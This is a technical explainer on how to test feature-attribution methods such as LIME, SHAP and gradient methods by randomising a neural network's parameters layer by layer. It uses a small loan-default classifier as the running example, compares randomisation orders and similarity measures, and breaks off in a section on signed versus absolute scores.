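# Testing how feature-attribution explanations respond to changes in a network's parameters, layer by layer

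## Feature attributions, network layers and the meanings of robustness

A feature-attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a score for its part in the model's prediction. For a model that assesses loan applications, the features might include the applicant's income, the size of the loan and the number of past late payments. The scores show how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. These methods are part of explainable AI, research that tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to people. Lenders and hospitals use them because neural networks often predict well but provide no readable explanation of how they reach a prediction.

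Two attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and usually there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Researchers therefore test the methods indirectly, for example by keeping the input fixed, changing the model's parameters, and measuring how much the scores change. To interpret the result, readers need to know what the parameters are, how each method depends on them, and whether a change in the scores is a good or bad sign.

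### A loan classifier with four layers

In *DLBacktrace*, Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on records from the lending company Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would repay in full. The network has four fully connected layers, fc1 to fc4, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before it.

A layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function r, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. For an input x the whole network is

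h₁ = r(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = r(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = r(W₃h₂ + b₃), f(x) = W₄h₃ + b₄

and a fixed function at the end converts the score f(x) into a probability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write feed-forward networks in general in this nested form.

The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every applicant, whereas the intermediate values h₁, h₂ and h₃ differ between applicants. Suppose the model has 20 input features and layers of 64, 32, 16 and 1 units. Layer fc1 has 20 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,344 parameters in total. Layer fc2 has 2,080, fc3 has 528 and fc4 has 17. Overwriting fc4 with random numbers changes only 17 of the model's 3,969 parameters, but every prediction depends on all 17.

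### Attributions, LIME and SHAP

An attribution is a list of numbers a₁, …, a_d that describe how much each of the d input features contributed to one prediction. Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as a function g that takes the model f and the input x and returns the list g(f, x). Testing an attribution method by changing the model's parameters makes sense only because g takes f as an argument. If the list depended on x alone, it would describe the input but contain no information about the model.

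LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It rests on the idea that a complicated function often looks nearly straight close to a single point. The method creates many altered copies z of the input, runs the network on each of them, and fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

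Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which components of the original input are present in the copy. D is a distance and σ a width, so that copies close to x have a weight near 1 and distant copies have little weight. The term Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of g are the attribution. LIME samples altered versions of the one input being explained. The original algorithm picks at random how many components to keep, and then which ones.

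Because the copies are random, two runs on the same network and the same applicant can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the weights favour nearby copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treated the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Anyone who compares LIME explanations before and after a change to the network has to account for this randomness, since part of the difference would have appeared without the change.

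SHAP is a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players are now the features, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. With M features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

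The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output to expect when one knows only the features in S. With two features the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

which is the average of what feature 1 adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives second. The scores and the average prediction always add up to f(x).

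A network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the absent features with values from background data, a set of reference rows, and averages the outputs. It samples these rows, and most practical versions also sample the sets S, since 20 features already allow more than a million of them. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features, but the usual shortcut treats features as independent and draws the absent values without regard to the known ones. The network may then score combinations that no real applicant has, such as a very large loan on a very small income.

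Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, obtains the same values by a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but with different weights. A sampled set with s of the M features present gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 20 features, a set containing one feature has a weight of 0.05, and a set containing ten has a weight of about one millionth. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights, with a squared loss and no complexity penalty, return the Shapley values, and that LIME's rule-of-thumb choices do not. LIME and SHAP can therefore disagree about an applicant even when both programs work correctly, because they measure somewhat different things.

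### Gradients and relevance propagation

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the network's outputs, while other methods work through its layers. The simplest of these is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to each unit's contribution to the weighted sum. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input features. Sankarapu and colleagues proposed DLBacktrace, a related method that treats the positive and negative parts of each sum separately.

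A change of parameters affects LIME and Kernel SHAP scores only if it alters the network's outputs on the sampled inputs. Relevance propagation uses the individual weights, so it can give different scores to two networks with identical outputs. Many researchers regard this as a defect, and Wang and colleagues list among the accepted axioms a rule that functionally equivalent models should get the same attribution.

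### Why the tests are indirect

We can check a loan classifier by comparing its predictions with what the borrowers later did, but no comparable record exists for attributions. Wang and colleagues point out that an attribution method has to find d unknown scores from a single prediction, a problem with infinitely many solutions unless we add further conditions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a true answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. That reasoning is what the attribution is supposed to reveal.

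*Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) used the weights of a logistic regression as a reference for judging explanations of a neural network for the same task. Logistic regression is a simple model with easily read weights, and credit analysts have long accepted it. LIME identified only two of the regression's top seven features. This result is hard to interpret because the regression and the network are different models. If they rely on different features, a correct explanation of the network should disagree with the regression.

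A more common approach is to use data whose important features are known in advance because someone annotated them or built them in. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the proposals of 362 publications into 41 groups of tests, and the group that uses such data had by far the most references, 119. But real loan records do not come with the important features marked, and a network may learn something other than the rule built into the data.

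The remaining option is to test for properties that a good attribution should have whatever the right answer is. Several of these properties are called "robustness".

### Three properties called robustness

Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers did not agree on what robustness means for an explanation. They proposed a common definition, under which a method is robust if its explanations stay the same or similar when the input, the model or the method's settings change.

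The trouble shows up in the scenario of model changes. There the survey requires that the new model predict about as well as the original. Yet it places in this group a test by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, who replaced a trained network with a randomly initialised one. A network with random weights predicts no better than a guess, and an explanation that stays the same after such a replacement is a failure. One definition cannot cover both cases. It is better to keep three properties apart:

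| Property | What the tester changes | High similarity between the two explanations is |
|---|---|---|
| Input stability | The input, slightly; the model stays fixed | Good |
| Parameter stability | The parameters, slightly; the model behaves almost as before | Good |
| Parameter sensitivity | The parameters, drastically; the change destroys what the model has learned | Bad |

A similarity of 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, is thus a respectable result for input stability but a poor one for parameter sensitivity. Readers can interpret the number only if they know whether high or low similarity is better. For example, a method that gives every applicant the same list of scores, whatever the model, has perfect input stability and perfect parameter stability. A test of parameter sensitivity would show that the method is worthless.

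Dembinsky and colleagues avoid the confusion by classifying the tests by aim. They place parameter randomisation under fidelity (an explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning), comparison of neighbouring inputs under continuity (similar cases should get similar explanations), and agreement between repeated runs on the same model and input under consistency. Other authors mix the aims. Sankarapu and colleagues, for example, report scores for MPRT, which normally stands for Model Parameter Randomisation Test, but they expand it as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and describe it as a measure of how far one can disturb an input before the explanation changes.

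Parameter stability is slightly more complicated than the table suggests. A lender that retrains its model each month would want the explanation for an unchanged applicant to stay roughly the same. But two equally accurate models may treat that applicant differently. If one relies on income and the other on payment history, their explanations should differ. Parameter stability must therefore require similar explanations only when the models' outputs are similar at and around the input in question.

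The condition holds exactly in a test by Kindermans and colleagues, which DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI review, describes on the review's website. The test adds a constant c to every input and adjusts the biases of the first layer to compensate. In the loan model, b₁ becomes b₁ − W₁c. Every later value in the network stays the same, so any change in the explanation is unwanted.

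### The principle of the randomisation test

The parameter randomisation test measures parameter sensitivity. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate its logic with a model that has two features and no layers to speak of:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of this function is (w₁, w₂), so the gradient explanation consists of the parameters themselves. If training produced the weights 3 and 1, the explanation is (3, 1) and feature 1 ranks first. If the weights are then replaced with random numbers, say −0.4 and 0.9, the explanation becomes (−0.4, 0.9). Feature 2 now ranks first by size, and feature 1 has changed sign. The explanation changed with the parameters, as it should. A method that simply returned the input values (x₁, x₂) would give the same explanation before and after, and the test would show that its output does not depend on the parameters.

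The procedure is the same on a real network. The tester computes the explanation for an input, overwrites the weights of one or more layers with random values, and computes the explanation again. If the two explanations are nearly identical, the method makes little use of what the network learned in those layers and cannot help someone debug the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods then in use for image classifiers behaved this way.

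Even in the two-feature model, some similarity between the scores before and after randomization can remain when the attribution method does depend on the weights. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the feature's distance from its average. (Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the baseline is the average. Adebayo and colleagues print half the weight in their formula for the linear case, apparently by mistake, since the gradient is the full weight at every point of the path.) Suppose an applicant is 5 units above the average on feature 1 and 0.1 above it on feature 2. The scores are 15 and 0.1 with the trained weights, and −2 and 0.09 with the random weights. Feature 1 still has the larger score in absolute value, although nothing of the trained model is left, because the applicant's unusual value on that feature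 outweighs the change in the weights.

High similarity after randomisation is therefore a reason to look closer, though how much similarity to expect depends on the method, the input and how one compares the two lists. Low similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a program that printed new random scores at every run would also produce it and pass the test.

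## Choosing which layers to randomise and in what order

In a parameter randomisation test, the tester can replace all of a network's learned weights at once or work through the layers one by one, starting from either end. DFKI lists the usual versions as full randomisation, single-layer randomisation, and cumulative randomisation from the top down or the bottom up. These versions can give different scores for the same model and attribution method, so a published score means little unless we know which version produced it.

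### Four procedures

Full randomisation compares the trained model with a model that has learned nothing. For the four-layer loan classifier the steps are:

1. Compute the attribution of every applicant in a test set with the trained model.
2. Copy the model and replace the parameters of fc1, fc2, fc3 and fc4 in the copy with random values.
3. Compute the attributions again with the copy, for the same applicants, with the same settings and background data.
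4. Calculate a similarity score for each applicant and average the scores.

The result shows whether the attribution depends on anything the model learned, but not on which layers.

Top-down randomisation, which Adebayo and colleagues call cascading randomisation, starts at the output layer and accumulates:

1. Replace fc4 and compare the new attributions with the originals.
2. Leave the random fc4 in place, replace fc3 as well, and compare with the originals again.
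3. Do the same with fc2 and then with fc1.

This gives a curve of four scores, which shows how much of the explanation remains when only the layers near the input still have their trained parameters.

Bottom-up randomisation runs the other way:

1. Replace fc1 and compare the new attributions with the originals.
2. Leave the random fc1 in place, replace fc2 as well, and compare again.
3. Do the same with fc3 and then with fc4.

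When layers are randomised cumulatively from the input upwards, the curve shows how much of the original explanation remains while the upper layers keep their trained weights but receive scrambled values from below. Randomising from the output downwards also ends with a fully random model, so the final scores for the two orders should agree, apart from differences due to the random weights drawn.

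Independent randomisation never has more than one random layer at a time:

1. Replace fc1 only and compare.
2. Restore the trained fc1, replace fc2 only, and compare.
3. Continue with fc3 and fc4, each time restoring the layer before.

This tests whether the attribution depends on what one particular layer learned, given that the rest of the model is intact.

A score labelled "fc2" can refer to three different models, depending on the test. The independent test randomises only fc2, which has 2,080 of the network's 3,969 parameters. The top-down test also randomises fc3 and fc4, for a total of 2,625 parameters, and the bottom-up test randomises fc1 and fc2, for a total of 3,424. If the independent score for fc2 is 0.4 and the top-down score is 0.1, we can't conclude anything about fc2 from the difference, because randomising fc4 may account for all of it.

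The steps of a cumulative curve do not measure each layer's separate effect. Suppose that in a top-down test, similarity falls from 1 to 0.1 when the tester randomises fc4, and stays at 0.1 when the tester randomises fc3 as well. Randomising fc3 alone might have changed the attribution just as much as randomising fc4 did, but the curve can't show this because similarity was already close to 0.

### Replacing the weights

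The most natural replacement is a fresh initialisation, meaning a new draw from the distribution that supplied the weights before training. One common choice is the Glorot normal initialiser. As Keras' *Layer weight initializers* documents, it draws from a truncated normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

√(2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs))

For fc1, with 20 inputs and 64 outputs, this is about 0.15. For fc4, with 16 inputs and one output, it is about 0.34.

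Adebayo and colleagues redrew the weights of their small convolutional network with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their results held when they tried a uniform distribution. In the loan model, 0.01 would be about 15 times smaller than the Glorot value in fc1 and 34 times smaller in fc4. With zero biases, and a function r that turns negative numbers into zero, this shrinkage multiplies from layer to layer. The scores of a fully random model would vary over 100,000 times less than with Glorot weights, and every applicant would get a probability of almost exactly one half. Such a common factor affects similarity measures that use the sizes of the scores, but not a rank correlation.

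Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) describe the test as a "random permutation of parameters", although Adebayo and colleagues drew new values. Shuffling preserves the scale of the layer's weights and any unusually large values. It also preserves their average, which can be a problem. If all 16 weights of fc4 are positive, they stay positive after every shuffle, so each hidden unit still pushes the score in the same direction.

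A compromise is to draw the new weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and the standard deviation of the layer's trained weights. This removes the learned arrangement and average but keeps the typical size. A second run with these weights is useful when training has changed a layer's scale a lot, because a fresh initialisation then changes both the arrangement of the weights and their scale.

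Another test for gradient-based methods leaves the weights unchanged. DFKI describes a proposal by Sixt and colleagues to insert a random activation vector at a chosen layer, which breaks the connection between the input and the layers above.

Whichever randomisation method they use, testers should repeat the procedure with several random seeds and look at the individual results as well as the mean. A single draw gives only one random model, and unusual draws aren't rare in a layer as small as the loan classifier's output layer, which has just 17 parameters.

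### Biases and stored statistics

If the randomised weights are very small and the biases keep their trained values, the biases alone determine which units are active. A unit with a negative bias returns zero for practically every applicant, and a unit with a positive bias is always on. The network becomes nearly linear and gives all applicants almost the same gradient. If every bias in a hidden layer is negative, the output may not vary at all, in which case the attribution is all zeros and its rank correlation is undefined. It is simpler to reset the biases together with the weights.

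Batch normalisation needs more care. The layer subtracts a stored mean from each incoming value, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The stored mean and standard deviation were collected during training. For example, a unit might have a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5. After the tester randomises the weights below, the incoming values might lie around 0 with a spread of 0.1. The normalisation layer turns them into values around −10, and unless the learned shift is large, the next non-linear function sets them all to zero. The signal stops there, and the attributions collapse for a reason unrelated to the attribution method.

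The tester can reasonably either reset batch normalisation's stored mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1, as in an untrained model, or recompute both by running the background data through the randomised network. Recomputing them keeps the signal in a normal range and requires no labels. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, Adebayo and colleagues randomised each block's weights, biases and batch-normalisation variables together.

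Software can also leave layers untouched without the tester noticing. Renate, a library for retraining neural networks, reinitialises a PyTorch model by calling each module's reset function. According to its documentation, this may also change stored values such as batch-normalisation statistics. If a module has no reset function, Renate logs a warning and skips it, so a custom layer could keep its trained weights. The tester can rule this out with a few lines of code that compare the parameters before and after the reset.

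### The experiments of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test on image classifiers. They randomised an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) in 17 steps from the output to the input. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, both on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The fully connected network is the closest of these models to a tabular classifier, though its inputs were pixels. Their remaining model was an Inception v4 network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays.

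The main comparison covered methods that work through the network's layers:

- the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients;
- SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input;
- GradCAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients;
- Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative entries to zero at each ReLU (a unit that turns negative numbers into zero) on the way back;
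- Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation.

The appendix adds relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and a perturbation method. LIME and Kernel SHAP were not among the methods in the experiments.

The gradient and GradCAM explanations changed clearly when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed on any model or dataset, even after complete randomisation. For the bone-age network, the Guided Backpropagation images from the trained model and from a model with random weights were virtually indistinguishable. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomising layers independently gave similar results.

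Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Its output looked very similar to Guided Backpropagation's. They also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input.

In a second experiment, the comparison model was not given random weights but trained on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Its weights have a full training history but encode no useful relation between images and labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and SmoothGrad explanations again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. This variant takes little compute for tabular data, where networks are small, and it doesn't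 require choosing a scale for random weights.

The 2018 results are poor evidence about how the same methods behave on loan records, because later work suggests that such results depend on the data and the task. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that parameter randomisation changed explanations more on text than on images. Binder and colleagues cite work by Yona and Greenfeld in which some methods appeared to fail because of the choice of task.

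### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

The more basic objection concerns the order of the layers. Binder and colleagues argue that top-down randomisation changes a model less than it seems to, and that a good attribution method should therefore retain some similarity. They divide the network into two parts:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

Here φ stands for the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and g for the upper layers, which the tester has randomised. If φ does not respond to a feature, no information about that feature reaches g, so the model cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights in g are. A good attribution method should give the feature a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

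Most common methods give little or no attribution to a feature that doesn't affect the network's output. The gradient for such a feature is zero, and so is its Shapley value if the program draws absent features independently of the known ones. LIME gives it a coefficient close to zero, apart from sampling noise.

A small loan model shows the effect. It has three features: income x₁, loan size x₂ and the weekday of the application x₃, all scaled to similar ranges. Its first layer has two units and almost ignores the weekday:

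h₁ = r(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01x₃), h₂ = r(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.02x₃), f(x) = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂

For an applicant with all three features equal to 1, both units are active, and the gradient is (4.5, −3.5, 0.03). If we replace the two output weights with −0.4 and 0.9, the gradient becomes (−1.7, 3.1, −0.022). Income and loan size have swapped ranks and changed sign, but the weekday is still last by a wide margin, as it will be for nearly every other draw. That leaves two likely rankings by absolute size, the original and the one with the top two features swapped, which have rank correlations of 1 and 0.5 with the original. The rank correlation therefore hardly ever falls below 0.5, even though the attribution method is working correctly.

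Replacing the first layer removes this floor. If the weekday's two weights become 0.8 and −1.1 and both units stay active, its gradient rises to 2.15, and the weekday may well rank above the other features.

Binder and colleagues looked for the same pattern in VGG-16, an image classifier. They kept the network unchanged up to layer 12, randomised the layers above it with five different seeds, and computed explanations by relevance propagation. The surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed prominent. They then explained the output of layer 12 without the upper layers and found a similar distribution of relevance. This fits the argument, although they illustrate it with only three images and one family of methods.

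Large intermediate values also tend to persist. Suppose some of the values that enter a random layer are at least K times as large as the others. Binder and colleagues proved that, with random normal weights of mean zero, the small values are unlikely to contribute as much to a unit as the large ones. When the large values make a positive contribution, the probability is at most

½ − arctan(K / γ) / π, where γ = √(number of small values / number of large values)

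If eight of the 16 values from fc3 are ten times as large as the other eight, this comes to about 3 per cent. The features that drive the eight large values will probably dominate the attribution, whatever the weights in fc4 are. The proof covers a single unit. Its link to attributions holds for gradient times input, Shapley values and some forms of relevance propagation, but not for the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the input.

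Skip connections preserve still more. A skip connection copies the input of a block of layers and adds it to the block's output, so information can pass around the weights in the block. If we approximate the layers above the block by a linear function, the model becomes a sum

f(x) ≈ A(x, random weights) + B(x)

in which B(x) does not depend on the replaced weights. An attribution method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts has to retain the explanation of B.

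ResNet-34, an image classifier built from such blocks, behaved as predicted. Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of one convolutional layer and found that the 1,000 class scores, or logits, were clearly correlated with the original ones. When they randomised a layer in the last block, the explanation also stayed largely the same. The relevance that passed through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the weaker part that passed through the random weights changed strongly. An attribution method whose explanation changed a lot would have been wrong here, because the model's output had not changed much.

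The ResNet-34 evidence comes from replacing one layer while the output layer keeps its trained weights, so it applies most directly to independent randomisation. The loan classifier has no skip connections, but some networks for tabular data do. For those networks, a tester should check how much the outputs have changed before interpreting a high similarity.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing scores only for features to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both refinements have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be the same for every model. Binder and colleagues also show that noisy attributions do well on the usual test, and report that its results conflict with those of tests that blur parts of the image. These two findings concern the similarity measure and the ranking of methods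 more than the choice of layers.

### Narrow layers before a single output

Tabular classifiers often have only one output, and randomising the output layer can then multiply every feature's attribution by the same factor. This rarely happens in image classifiers with many classes and wide layers. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single unit h. The model's score is f(x) = wh + b, and after randomisation it is w′h + b′. Any attribution that scales with the output, such as the gradient, Integrated Gradients or an exact SHAP value of f, is multiplied by w′/w. With w = 2 and w′ = −0.6, the scores (15, −4, 1) become (−4.5, 1.2, −0.3). Every sign has flipped, but the order by absolute value is the same.

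The rank correlation of the absolute scores is 1 for every draw. The correlation of the signed scores is 1 when w′ has the same sign as w and −1 when it has the opposite sign, and it averages about zero over many draws. Reporting only this average would suggest that the explanation had changed completely, although no draw changed the relative importance of the features.

A layer of 16 units avoids the exact result but can come close to it. The gradient behaves as in the example if only one unit is active near an applicant, or if all the units rise and fall together across applicants. The tester can check for the second case by computing the correlations among the outputs of fc3 on the test set. If they are high, randomising fc4 will do little more than rescale or flip the attribution, so the first informative step of a top-down test is the one that also randomises fc3.

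### Evidence on bottom-up order

Binder and colleagues mention bottom-up randomisation as a possible remedy, since it destroys the strongly active features at the start, but did not test it. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the two orders in a supplement, using the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They measured the similarity of the explanations with SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images.

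Randomising a single layer reduced accuracy to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, in both orders. However, the explanations' similarity to the originals fell faster in bottom-up order, and the differences between attribution methods became smaller. Guided Backpropagation and one variant of relevance propagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in top-down order, changed more in bottom-up order. Part of the failure that Adebayo and colleagues reported for Guided Backpropagation in 2018 may therefore come from the order in which they randomised the layers.

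To find the reason, Hedström and colleagues randomised only the first or only the last layer with parameters and examined explanations of an intermediate layer as well as of the output. Randomising the first layer disturbed both explanations, while randomising the last changed only the explanation of the output, and by less. This agrees with the argument about g(φ(x)), because the intermediate layer's values don't depend on the layers above it.

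The experiment also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. After one step, accuracy was at chance level in both orders, but the explanations differed a great deal. Accuracy can mislead even more when the model has a single output. If randomising fc4 only flips the sign of the score, accuracy may drop far below chance even though the model still separates good from bad borrowers as well as before. A better measure compares the scores f(x) before and after randomisation, for instance by their correlation across applicants.

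The order had only a slight effect on how the attribution methods ranked, which Hedström and colleagues think may be due to the similarity measure's sensitivity to noise. They caution that bottom-up randomisation needs further empirical study, and suggest that skipping the intermediate steps and comparing the trained model with a fully random one may be more consistent. Their comparison covers two image classifiers, and a tabular network may behave differently. A random fc1 gives every feature weights of about the same size, so if the inputs are not on a common scale, the features with the largest values will dominate many attributions.

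### Library defaults

Xplique, an explainability library for TensorFlow models, has a version of the test that suits large image classifiers better than small tabular ones. According to Xplique's *Model Randomization Metric*, the default is to randomise the top 25 per cent of the layers, starting at the output and using 42 as the random seed, and return the mean Spearman rank correlation between the attributions before and after. If we count only the four fully connected layers of the loan model, 25 per cent is fc4 alone. The default score would then depend on 17 random numbers, drawn once, in the layer where randomisation may only rescale or flip the attribution.

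Users can change the stopping point to another fraction, a layer number or a layer name, and can start from the input by setting `reverse` to false. The documentation doesn't specify how the program redraws weights or handles biases and normalisation statistics, so anyone who reports an Xplique score should inspect the randomised copy.

Quantus, the evaluation library that Hedström and colleagues used, works with PyTorch and TensorFlow models and counts the layers it can randomise. Comparing that count with the number of layers in the model can show whether any layers would keep their trained weights. Users should set the layer order explicitly and report it with the library version.

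### Choices for a tabular classifier

| Decision | Suggested choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attribution depend on learning at all? | Full randomisation | No trained weights remain, and the order of the layers doesn't matter |
| Layer-by-layer curve | Bottom-up, with top-down alongside | Top-down order leaves irrelevant features and large values in place; the evidence for bottom-up order is still thin |
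| Role of one layer | Independent randomisation, compared only with other independent scores | A cumulative score for the same layer describes a different model |
| Output layer of a single-output model | Never the only layer in the test | Randomising it may just rescale or flip the attribution |
| New weights | Fresh initialisation, then a second run at the trained scale | The second run separates the loss of learning from a change of scale |
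| Biases | Reset with the weights | Trained biases can switch units on or off for all applicants |
| Normalisation statistics | Recompute on background data | Old statistics can block the signal |
| Random draws | Several seeds, with individual results | Scores of 1 and −1 can average to zero |
| Check on the model | Correlation of f(x) before and after | Accuracy can fall to chance or below while much of the model's behaviour survives |
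| Software | Order, layers, redraw method and version in the report | Defaults may cover only part of the network |

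## Choosing how to compare explanations before and after

After randomising the model, the tester has two attributions for each applicant and needs a formula to turn them into one similarity score. The choice of formula can decide the result. In the example below, the same two attributions have a rank correlation of −0.4 if the tester keeps the minus signs and 0.9 if the tester drops them.

The example uses a linear model with five features, all measured in standard deviations, and a single applicant. Each SHAP score is the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the average. The random weights are unrelated to the trained ones.

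| Feature | Distance from average | Trained weight | SHAP, trained | Random weight | SHAP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.75 | −3 |
| Savings | −2 | 1.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Late payments | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Credit history | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 |

### Four measures for tabular attributions

Let a₁, …, a_d be the attribution from the trained model and b₁, …, b_d the one from the random model. Spearman's rank correlation replaces every score with its rank, rᵢ in the first list and sᵢ in the second. If no scores are tied, it equals

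ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / [d(d² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With the highest value ranked 1, the ranks in the example are (1, 5, 4, 2, 3) and (5, 4, 1, 3, 2). The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/120 = −0.4.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures each from the average of its list:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

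Cosine similarity has the same form but measures the scores from zero:

c = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √[Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²]

Top-k overlap is the share of the k features with the largest absolute scores in one list that are also in the top k of the other. A stricter version counts a feature only if its score has the same sign in both lists.

| Measure | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.40 | 0.90 |
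| Pearson | −0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cosine | −0.63 | 0.95 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0.50 |

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) chose Spearman's coefficient because they saw ranking the inputs as the main use of an explanation. The coefficient also limits the influence of any single score. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6) have a Pearson correlation of 0.63, almost entirely because of the last pair, but a Spearman correlation of −0.14.

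However, Spearman's coefficient gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as a swap at the top. In a model with 20 features, perhaps 12 have scores close to zero, and sampling noise in LIME or SHAP can reorder these 12 on every run. If a lender tells applicants only the three main reasons for a decision, top-3 overlap is more relevant. Cosine similarity is useful when the sizes of the scores matter, because it measures them from zero, which means no contribution, and not from their average, which usually has no meaning in an attribution.

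### Structural similarity and the order of columns

Many of the published tests on images use the structural similarity index, SSIM. It slides a small window over both attribution maps and calculates in each position

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means within the window, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the values. The final score is the average over all windows. Comparing values within windows makes sense for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

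The columns of a loan table have no such neighbours. Suppose four features have the scores (4, 3, 2, 1) before randomisation and (3, 4, 1, 2) after. With two windows of two columns each and the constants set to zero, SSIM is −1, because within each window one list rises where the other falls. Swapping the second and third columns of the table changes the lists to (4, 2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 4, 2) and raises SSIM to 0.92, while Spearman's coefficient stays at 0.6.

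Computing SSIM with a single window over all columns would remove the dependence on column order, but SSIM would then be little more than a correlation with a penalty for differences in mean and spread. Histograms of oriented gradients, another image measure that Adebayo and colleagues used, also depend on the position of pixels. DFKI's *Helper Functions*, a catalogue of the components that evaluation metrics share, lists SSIM among the specialised measures for image maps, and rank correlations and top-k overlap for feature attributions in general.

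### Signs and shared zeros

Comparing absolute values ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Two explanations then count as similar even if an applicant's income has a positive attribution in one and a negative one in the other.

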